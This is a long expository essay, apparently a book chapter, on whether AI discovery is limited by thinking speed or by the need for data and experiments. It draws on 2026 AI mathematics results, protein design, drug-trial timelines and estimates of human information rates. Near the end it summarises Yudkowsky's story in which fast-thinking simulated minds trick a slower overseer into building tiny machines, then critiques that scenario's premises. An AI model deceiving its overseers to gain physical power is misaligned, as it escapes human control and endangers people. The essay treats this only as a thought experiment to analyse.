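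Children can infer simple causes from very little evidence. Alison Gopnik and other psychologists study this with a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on top of it. In a 2001 experiment, one block set off the machine by itself, while another did so only when the first block was there too. After a few trials, three- and four-year-olds usually concluded that only the first was a blicket.

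A few trials are enough because there are few possibilities. With three blocks, each of which is or isn't a blicket, and two possible rules for how blickets work, there are at most 16 hypotheses. Four well-chosen yes/no results could identify the right one. The child has to assume that only the blocks matter, not the colour of the table or the time of day.

In 2014 Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues changed the rule so that the machine needed two particular blocks at once. Four-year-olds and adults watched six trials under this rule, then six more with new blocks. Block D alone failed three times, block E alone failed once, and D and F together worked twice. These results mean that F is a blicket and D isn't if one blicket is enough, but that both are if the machine needs two. Children tended to choose both, while adults mostly kept assuming that one blicket is enough. The adults' prior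 is usually right, since most switches work alone, but here it made them slower to learn from the same dozen trials.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version of the task and let them choose which objects to test. The models did well when one blicket was enough but had trouble when the machine needed two, even when the evidence for that rule was just as good. Their pattern of answers resembled adults' more than children's, perhaps because adults wrote most of their training text. The bias shrank greatly when the models had to list possible rules and eliminate those that the evidence contradicted. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that leading models have since become much better at discovering unfamiliar rules.

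### The 1911 test

In all these tests, people designed the possible experiments and decided which quantities the learner could measure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more open test. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as suggesting that researchers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

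Einstein had little new data to work with. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, points out that Newton's theory was extremely accurate and that Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce, and could have explained Mercury's orbit by assuming an unseen planet. Zahavy concludes that Einstein's advance came from a leap to new principles, and that language models can't make such leaps.

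Einstein could draw on a great deal of old data when he developed general relativity. Newton had shown with pendulums that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration, to within one part in a thousand. By Einstein's time, Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. In Newton's theory, this proportionality is a coincidence. Einstein based a principle on it, that someone in a small closed room cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration. He also used Mercury's orbit to choose between theories. The equations he reached in November 1915 gave the correct orbit, which the draft theory he published in 1913 had not.

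Zahavy's claim that language models can't make the leap is also hard to reconcile with GPT-6's results in Huang and colleagues' simulators. GPT-6 found new terms in 39 percent of the problems where no model could recall even the published formula. But it added terms for quantities the researchers had already named, which is a much smaller conceptual change than replacing gravitational force with curved space and time.

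The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had the idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907 and had published it by 1911, along with the prediction that gravity bends light. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore start with part of the discovery already made. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model given all of Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest, including the mathematics that took Einstein and Marcel Grossmann years. A cutoff before 1905, with special relativity as the goal, would leave out all of Einstein's work on relativity. Mentat's *The Einstein test* reports that Hassabis has also proposed this version, and that he said in May 2026 current systems "clearly can't" pass it.

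Some models trained only on old text already exist. Michael Hla's *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and trained on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905. According to Mentat, a hobbyist has tried a version of the test, but a model of that size had little chance of deriving relativity, and nobody has reported a derivation. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1931, so it can't be used for the 1911 test.

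The shortage of old text is a serious obstacle. Even talkie's corpus is only about a fortieth of the 10 trillion tokens used earlier as an example for a leading model. With 100 million tokens, the best methods for training on limited text matched the results of ordinary training on 13 times as many. The same gain would make talkie's corpus equivalent to about 3.4 trillion tokens. Researchers would also have to keep out later knowledge, which can get in through a modern preface, a wrongly dated scan or fine-tuning on conversations written today.

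A failure would therefore be hard to interpret. The model might have had too little text to learn to reason well, whatever its ability to invent theories. Einstein took eight years to get from his first idea to the final equations, and nearly all the physicists of 1911 would have failed, so failing the test would not show that a system is worse at science than a typical physicist.

Success would be impressive, but researchers would have to check how much help the system had. If they prompted it with Mercury's orbit and Eötvös's experiment, they would have done part of the task themselves by picking this evidence out of the whole scientific record. If they ran it 10,000 times and found general relativity among the answers, they would have selected it using knowledge that nobody had in 1911. Current models have difficulty selecting their best answer. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini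 often tried a better formula than the one it submitted, although the difference was much smaller for GPT-6.

A fair success would show that a machine can derive a fundamental theory from the existing record without new experiments, but not that such a theory needs little data in total. The record, which Einstein also depended on, includes centuries of astronomy and many unproductive experiments. In the formula for learning time, his eight years were almost entirely thinking time, so a faster thinker could have finished sooner.

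The theory accounted for Mercury's orbit at once, but testing its prediction about starlight required a total solar eclipse. A German expedition went to Russia to photograph the one in August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians detained its leader. British astronomers made the measurement in May 1919, three and a half years after Einstein had finished his equations.

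## Mathematics and laboratory biology compared

A mathematical theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, so a computer can check a complete proof without any new observation. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, animals to age and patients to recover or get worse. AI companies now use similar general-purpose models in both fields, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much the waiting matters.

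### Open problems in 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 fell in six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Few of the results were counterexamples, which might seem the easiest kind for a computer to find. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

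The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking in the paid Pro version of ChatGPT.

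*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The model tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the cost including failures was $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary. Of the results, 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

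Publicly available models did much worse in a controlled test that summer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models $300 of computing for each of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the others solved none. Bloom had picked hard problems, and the models had to write computer-checkable proofs without help. OpenAI's October results came from a stronger internal model, and fewer than half had computer-checkable proofs at release.

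### How a proof is found and checked

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can.

OpenAI began its attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September 2026. It used 10,000 agents, according to the title of TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*. According to OpenAI's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents had a solution after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. If all the agents worked the whole time, they did about 100 years of work in less than four days, though much of it was presumably duplicated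 or wasted.

The 88 hours do not include some human work that probably helped. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem, with a lot of help from AI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. Such rumours are useful because they suggest that a solution is within reach and worth paying for. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts the pair had put into OpenAI's coding tool. By his account, OpenAI said that the model did not look up user data, but the company did not answer the question about training.

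Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Each step has to follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. Checking a short proof takes seconds. If a step fails, Lean reports where, so a model can fix that step and try again.

Developers can also use the checker to produce training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, practised on tens of millions of mathematical statements written in Lean. It tried to prove or disprove each one, and training made it more likely to reuse the steps in its successful proofs. The checker verified the proofs, so no person had to mark them. This is reinforcement learning, and few other subjects have a reward that is so hard to earn with a wrong answer.

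A proof checker doesn't show which ideas are worth pursuing, though, and a long argument may receive no reward until its last gap is closed. In the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean version came after the solution, so the agents seem to have looked for the argument mostly in ordinary mathematical writing and used Lean to confirm it.

Checking scales to very long proofs. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later after confirming four things:

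1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

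Only the first of these depends on human judgement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes a separate check, done on university computers, that ran all 175,187 files through the kernel and also finished the day after the release.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with AI help, still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. The same difficulty arose in October with the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read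 without AI help. A model that only needs to use a theorem can do so at once, before mathematicians understand why it is true.

In the formula for learning time, e ranges from seconds to hours for a proof and p can be in the thousands, so thinking takes nearly all of the time, as it did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an extreme case. An internal Claude model, working without human input, wrote 14 million tokens while finding the core of a method that overturned a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

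The Riemann proof took longer and involved months of guidance from Alpöge. A number theorist quoted by Torres points out that it also draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Mathematics needs no new observations, but the models had centuries of other people's results to learn from.

### From a protein design to a medicine

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so designing a molecule that binds to a chosen target is a common first step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how the company's general-purpose models design such molecules. A model proposes how two proteins might fit together, then writes and runs code to explore shapes that would allow that fit.

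In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model from 2023, reported a success rate of 19 percent.

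The success rate was much higher when the model started from proteins that already worked. When it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 70 percent of the 182 new versions bound. The existing antibody is a strong prior because it narrows the search to sequences close to one that already works.

A model with a higher success rate can save a laboratory materials while saving hardly any time. If each design has a 10.9 percent chance of binding, independently of the others, the laboratory needs 26 designs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At 19 percent, it needs 15. It would normally test either number in a single batch.

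Binding is also only an early step toward a cure. The table gives typical times for the stages that follow. The figures up to animal testing come from *How to improve R&D productivity*, a 2010 paper by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The rest are averages from a 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, on trials between 2011 and 2020.

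| Stage | What researchers find out | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, including computer design and laboratory tests | Whether a molecule binds, works in cells and could become a drug | 4.5 years |
| Animal studies and other safety tests | Whether it is safe enough to try in people | 1 year |
| Phase I trial | What dose a small group of people can tolerate | 2.3 years |
| Phase II trial | Whether it seems to help patients | 3.6 years |
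| Phase III trial | How its benefits and harms compare with a placebo or existing treatment in a large group | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | 1.3 years |

The whole process takes about 16 years. If AI cut discovery from 4.5 years to a day, it would still take 11.5.

Most candidates also fail. Only 7.9 percent of the drugs that entered phase I were approved, so a company needs about 13 candidates for each success. Better designs could improve those odds. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase I, compared with 52 percent in the industry report. In phase II the rate was about 40 percent, compared with 29 percent, but only ten molecules had got that far. This pattern makes sense if AI is better at designing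 safe molecules than at choosing the right target. A molecule that works as designed will still fail if its target has little to do with the disease.

### A model and a robotic laboratory

Some biological experiments are fast enough for a model to learn from the results and try again. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots prepared them and measured how much protein each produced, and the model used the results to plan the next round.

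Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost of making the test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40 percent below the best earlier result of $698.

The experiment tested about 6,000 mixtures per round, for a total of 36,000. If each reaction took four hours, running them one after another would have taken more than 16 years, so parallel testing saved a great deal of time. It's harder to say how much GPT-5's choices contributed, because a simpler program could also find improvements with that many attempts.

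The task was also unusually convenient. The test protein glows, so a machine can measure the result directly, and a bad mixture harms nobody. The team used only one protein, and the recipe may work less well for others. People still had to prepare and load materials.

### AlphaFold and the stored experiments

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, looks like evidence that AI can do without experiments. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as a laboratory could measure it. Finding one structure by experiment could take months or years, while AlphaFold usually takes minutes or hours. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

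AlphaFold's main training took weeks, but it relied on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined through half a century of experiments. The structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive started in 1971. Its curators estimate that determining one structure again would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing AlphaFold's training set would cost roughly $17 billion.

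AlphaFold also compares each protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. These sequences are in effect the results of another very long series of experiments, since organisms whose proteins stopped working mostly died out.

Few other biological questions have an archive like this. Scientists add more than 10,000 structures to the Protein Data Bank each year, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves only about 50 new drugs. A model that predicts which drugs work in people would have far fewer successes to learn from. Failed trials are also informative, but companies often publish little about why a drug failed.

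### How fast the outside world allows

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, trained as a biophysicist. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that people should ask how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and what else the task needs. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and experiments on them take time.
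- **The need for data.** Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead, however good the predictor.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, ethics and habits rule out some experiments and slow down others.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

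Even so, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what biologists would otherwise have done in 50 to 100. AI systems could work around many of the limits by inventing better methods, as researchers did with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists first noticed the bacterial defence system it came from in the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone used it to edit genes. Amodei thinks many such discoveries remain for someone clever enough to spot them.

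Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much slower pace, with the largest economic effects taking decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. A program can teach itself chess by playing against itself, because each game produces a result it can learn from. For driving or medicine, developers have to collect experience in the real world, and safety limits how quickly they can do that. Much of the knowledge in organisations is also unwritten, so a model can't learn it by reading.

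One of their examples is software that the health records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. More thinking would not have revealed this without data from other hospitals.

The mathematics results are weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because a proof is one of the few products that need no real-world testing. Medicine is a better test of the disagreement. Amodei accepts that trials take time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can speed up parts of research, so the dispute is largely about how much of the 16 years is due to biology and how much to organisation.

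Much of the time that drug trials take seems to go on organisation. In a phase II trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company Insilico Medicine discovered with AI, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The average phase II lasts 3.6 years. Some drugs need much longer treatment than this one, but companies also spend a lot of the time raising money, getting permission, recruiting patients and deciding what to do next.

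### Ways to shorten the wait

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence of how much time organisations can save. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer got a dose on 16 March, the phase III trial began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Authorisation came 340 days after Moderna settled the design, so designing the vaccine faster would have saved less than 1 percent of the total time.

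Moderna and the US government saved years by preparing each stage before the previous one had finished and by paying for manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. They also relied on a decade or more of earlier research on coronaviruses and mRNA, the genetic material in the vaccine.

Testing many people at once saved time as well. A vaccine trial has to continue until enough participants fall ill. If it needs D cases and has N participants, half of whom get a placebo, the expected time is

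t = D / (N·λ·(1 − v/2))

where λ is the yearly rate of illness without the vaccine and v is the share of cases it prevents. For 151 cases among 30,000 people, with a yearly rate of 1.5 percent and a vaccine that prevents 60 percent of cases, t is just under six months. Twice as many participants would halve it.

More effective drugs would need smaller trials, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for optimism. A common rule of thumb is that each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that regulators move faster when the benefit is obvious. This could well be right, but the speedup depends on AI finding much more effective drugs.

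Another way to save time is to measure something that changes before the patient's health does, such as the amount of virus in the blood. This has worked well for HIV, but it badly misled doctors about two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. They prescribed the drugs for years because they suppressed the irregular heartbeats that often come before sudden death. Discovering the mistake required counting deaths. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died over an average of about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

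Simulation could replace some experiments, and the FDA announced in 2025 that it would begin phasing out animal testing for some drugs in favour of computer models and tests on human cells. But a model of the body can't be relied on to predict effects that nobody has measured, just as the Atari agents could only guess what was behind an unopened door. Simulation would be most useful for new drugs that resemble old ones.

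Automated laboratories and better-chosen experiments help most in the early stages, where each round takes hours or days. Human trials have fewer rounds, and some must be done in order. Researchers give a new drug to a few people at a low dose before they give it to more people or raise the dose, because otherwise an unexpectedly toxic drug would harm all the participants at once. A better prediction of the safe dose could reduce the number of steps, but as long as the prediction can be wrong, a few people will still have to take the drug before others do.

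Finding a rare side effect depends on how many people are tested, so large trials can do it quickly. To be 95 percent confident that a harm affects fewer than 1 person in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 people without a single case. Delayed side effects take time to appear, however large the trial. From the 1940s doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who were between 15 and 22 when they fell ill.

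## A learner that thinks and reads much faster

A learner that needs a lot of data or many attempts could still finish early if it worked fast enough, and electronics are much faster than nerve cells. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares their speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a 2-gigahertz processor completes 2 billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while processors can exchange them at the speed of light, 2.5 million times faster.

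Slow neurons limit how many steps a brain can take one after another. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain makes up for this by having billions of neurons work at once.

### How fast models write

Clock rate is a poor guide to speed of thought, because a processor does very little in one cycle. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed GPT-6 Astra's output speed as 67 tokens a second at its highest reasoning setting. That is about 15 milliseconds per token, or 30 million cycles at 2 gigahertz. Each token has to pass through the network's layers in order, and the chips spend much of the time fetching weights from memory.

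The table compares several models with a narrator speaking English at the recommended 160 words a minute.

| Model | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Ratio to narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 3,000 | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89 | 4,000 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 4,200 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 139 | 6,300 | 39 |
| Celeris-1, the fastest model measured | 1,581 | 71,000 | 445 |

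So the leading models write roughly 20 to 40 times as fast as a person talks, far short of ten million. Anthropic sells a fast mode for *Claude Fable 5.2* that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price.

Output speed alone doesn't determine how long a task takes, because models differ in how much they write before they answer. GPT-6 Astra took under 3 seconds to begin answering at its low reasoning setting and almost six minutes at its highest, even though it produced tokens slightly faster at the highest. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.2, the top scorer on its combined index of tests, took 41.5 minutes per task at its highest setting. Beam 1.0 took 1.9 minutes but scored 18, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. The index has no times for people on the same tasks, so it doesn't show how much faster these models work than a person.

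### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how fast people think from the number of different actions they could choose among in a given time. A fast typist enters 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about 1 bit of information, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. The estimate ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't change the text.

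Slow fingers don't seem to be what limits people to about 10 bits a second. One speedcuber studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the player took in nearly 12 bits a second while hardly moving. Zheng and Meister's other examples range from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough figure for a fairly wide range.

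Estimates of the information rate of speech depend on how much the listener can predict. At 1 bit per character, the narrator conveys 13 bits a second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* estimates about 39 bits a second for each of 17 languages. Their syllables carry between 5 and 8 bits each, and speakers of languages with more information per syllable tend to say fewer syllables a second. The estimate of 39 bits would be lower if it accounted for everything a listener can guess from the topic and the rest of the sentence.

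The senses take in far more than this. Each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister call the hundred-million-fold drop from this rate to that of behaviour perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. Much of the drop happens inside the eye, because the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits a second. The measured rate used earlier for a child's visual data was only about 10 million bits a second.

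Critics mostly object to what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, accepts it for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts the limit for various mental tasks at just under 50 bits a second. Angle runs a company that makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest, but his figure is within the range Zheng and Meister report.

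Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the number is low because it counts only choices. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn next. The fingers, muscles and spinal cord do finely timed work to carry out each choice, but that work isn't counted. We don't yet know whether people also have a much faster inner stream of plans and ideas, because every measurement so far comes from someone acting through an ordinary body.

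Elon Musk's company Neuralink is developing brain implants partly so that people can communicate with computers faster than their fingers allow. Zheng and Meister predict that, even with an implant, Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work as well. If they are right, such implants won't speed people up, while machines can still get faster.

The estimate would also change the comparison between a child's data and a language model's. At 10 bits a second, a 12-year-old would have taken in about 2 billion bits in 56,000 waking hours, or about 1/80,000 of the information in a 40-trillion-token corpus. Under the retinal estimate, the child took in 15 times as much information as the corpus contains. Even someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

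But people might learn from visual detail that they can't report. Zheng and Meister doubt that this adds much. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to a world where lines pointed within about 20 degrees of vertical instead of in every direction. That change takes only about 2 bits to describe, but it is a very simple regularity. Learning what thousands of objects look like takes much more information, and nobody has measured how quickly people absorb it. So the 10 bits are good evidence of how fast people act and report, but much weaker evidence of how fast they learn.

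### Thirty trillion tokens in 90 days

Models read much faster than they write, because they can process many stretches of existing text at once but have to produce new text in order. Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range for leading models, in 90 days:

30 × 10¹² tokens / (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.9 million tokens a second

A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 0.7 tokens a second. The model therefore takes in tokens about five million times as fast.

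The same model needs 150,000 times as much text as the 200 million tokens Patel assumes for an adult. A learner that needs k times as many samples and processes them s times as fast takes k/s times as long. For this model, k/s is 150,000 divided by about 5.2 million, or 1/35. The person needs 75,000 waking hours, which is nearly 13 years, and the model needs 2,160 hours. If the model needed 35 times as much text as it does now, it would take as many hours as the person.

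The rate of 3.9 million tokens a second is the combined speed of thousands of chips, each processing some of the text. The computer combines their results into one change to the weights at each training step. If each step used 30 million tokens, the run would have a million steps of almost eight seconds each. The model would therefore update its weights less than eight times a minute, despite how fast it reads. More chips would shorten the run only up to the largest useful batch size, as McCandlish and colleagues found.

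This works for text because people have already written it. When machines have to gather experience from the physical world in real time, s is roughly the number of machines practising at once. If a robot needs 150,000 times as much practice as a person, it would take 150,000 robots practising at once to learn as fast as one person.

Slow feedback makes this harder still. Suppose a person learns a job from ten projects that last a month each, and a model needs 1,000. One copy of the model would take 83 years. A thousand copies could do one project each and finish in a month, if a company could find that many projects, but they would all make beginners' mistakes because none could learn from the others' results. If the model needs 20 rounds of 50 simultaneous projects, with an update to its weights after each round, it takes 20 months, which is twice as long as the person takes, however fast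 the model reads.

Bostrom points out that a billion copies of a program could pool what they learn by synchronising every hour, so that each knew whatever any of them had discovered. People can't do this with physical skills. Jiang explains that copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else wouldn't work unless it matched the other person's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting errors. This is much less of a problem for robots of the same model, because their bodies are nearly identical. Pooling lets these robots share their practice, but it doesn't reduce the total amount they need.

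A company can sometimes generate the data instead. At 100 tokens a second each, 39,000 copies of a model could write text as fast as the training run processes it. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check much of what they write, so the text can contain reliable new results. They could write just as much about an untested drug, but nobody could learn from the text whether the drug works.

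### The argument from speed

Some writers argue that a fast enough machine would hardly need to wait for the world. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's book, describes a "speed superintelligence" that does what a person does, only faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* imagines what such a mind could do with very little data.

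In the story, people live in a simulation run by much slower aliens, who send them a picture of about 4 million bits by making stars flicker at one bit a second. Many brilliant scientists study it for ten years until a second picture arrives, and by the third they have a good theory of the aliens' physics. Later they read some of the aliens' research papers and trick an alien into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. Between the first conversation and the end, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for the people.

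Taken together, the two versions rest on three premises:

1. Machines can think far faster than people.
2. Discovery consists mostly of thinking.
3. Thinking can replace most of the observation that would otherwise be necessary.

**Thinking speed.** The story exaggerates for effect. Half a billion years in three days is a speedup of about 60 billion, 6,000 times Bostrom's ratio of processor speed to neuron speed. Today's models write a few dozen times as fast as people talk. A speedup much smaller than the story's would still be very important.

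Developers can also run many copies of a model, but copies are not always a substitute for speed. In an example from the reading group's guide, someone working ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately are only a bit quicker than one. Copies help more when a problem splits into parts or has many possible approaches. According to Zheng and Meister, even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, whereas a machine can examine thousands at once. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem is an example of how much time copies can save.

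Bostrom (2009), in his short essay *Superintelligence*, which predates the book of the same name, suggests that human brain power is "arguably" the main limit on the pace of civilisation, because someone had to think of every invention and theory. That shows discovery requires thinking, but not that thinking takes most of the time. *Superintelligence 6* summarises the opposite view of the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects that if people thought faster, slower processes would soon limit progress.

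If thinking takes up a share f of the total time, infinitely fast thinking makes the whole process 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast if f is 50 percent, and ten times as fast if it is 90 percent. Discovery would become 1,000 times faster only if thinking took up 99.9 percent of the time. Thinking may take up close to that share in proving theorems, but it doesn't in drug development.

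A dispute in the comments on the reading group's guide shows why the share is hard to estimate. One participant counted significant advances per scientist and found that they fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The participant blamed organisation, saying that scientists can't keep up with most of what others produce. A physicist replied that the easy experiments had run out. The first graphene experiment only required putting the material on a surface and attaching a few wires. Later, a publishable experiment required stacking graphene and boron nitride in exact positions, adding wires and destroying the surface underneath, all without leaving a blemish.

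A fast reader would help a lot if the problem is that nobody can keep up with the literature. At the rate of the training run above, a system could read nearly 400 papers of 10,000 tokens each per second. It would help much less if the problem is that experiments have become harder to build. We can't tell from the counts which problem matters more, and the counts come from lists of famous advances, which may leave out many recent ones.

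**Whether thinking can replace observation.** Yudkowsky accepts the limit from the guessing game, that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But he argues that people are nowhere near this limit. His ideal learner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer could run it, but it shows that a limit on learning can be far above what people achieve.

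He is probably right about that. About 43 bits could pick one formula out of 10 trillion, and a single frame of video contains millions. But those bits can help choose between theories only if they depend on which theory is true. Three frames of Yudkowsky's falling apple might suggest general relativity to a superintelligence, but they couldn't confirm it. In ordinary video, the apple falls about 2 centimetres in that time. General relativity changes the predicted distance by roughly one part in a billion, less than the width of an atom, so no webcam could record the difference.

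The people in the story also have to wait for observations. After years of work on the first picture, they still have two leading theories, one of which treats the picture as a view of objects in five dimensions. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to decide between them. After the third, they have to make major changes to their laws of motion. They learn a great deal from each picture, but they can't work out what the next one will contain, even with a whole civilisation thinking for ten years. They also need the aliens' laboratories to affect the aliens' world.

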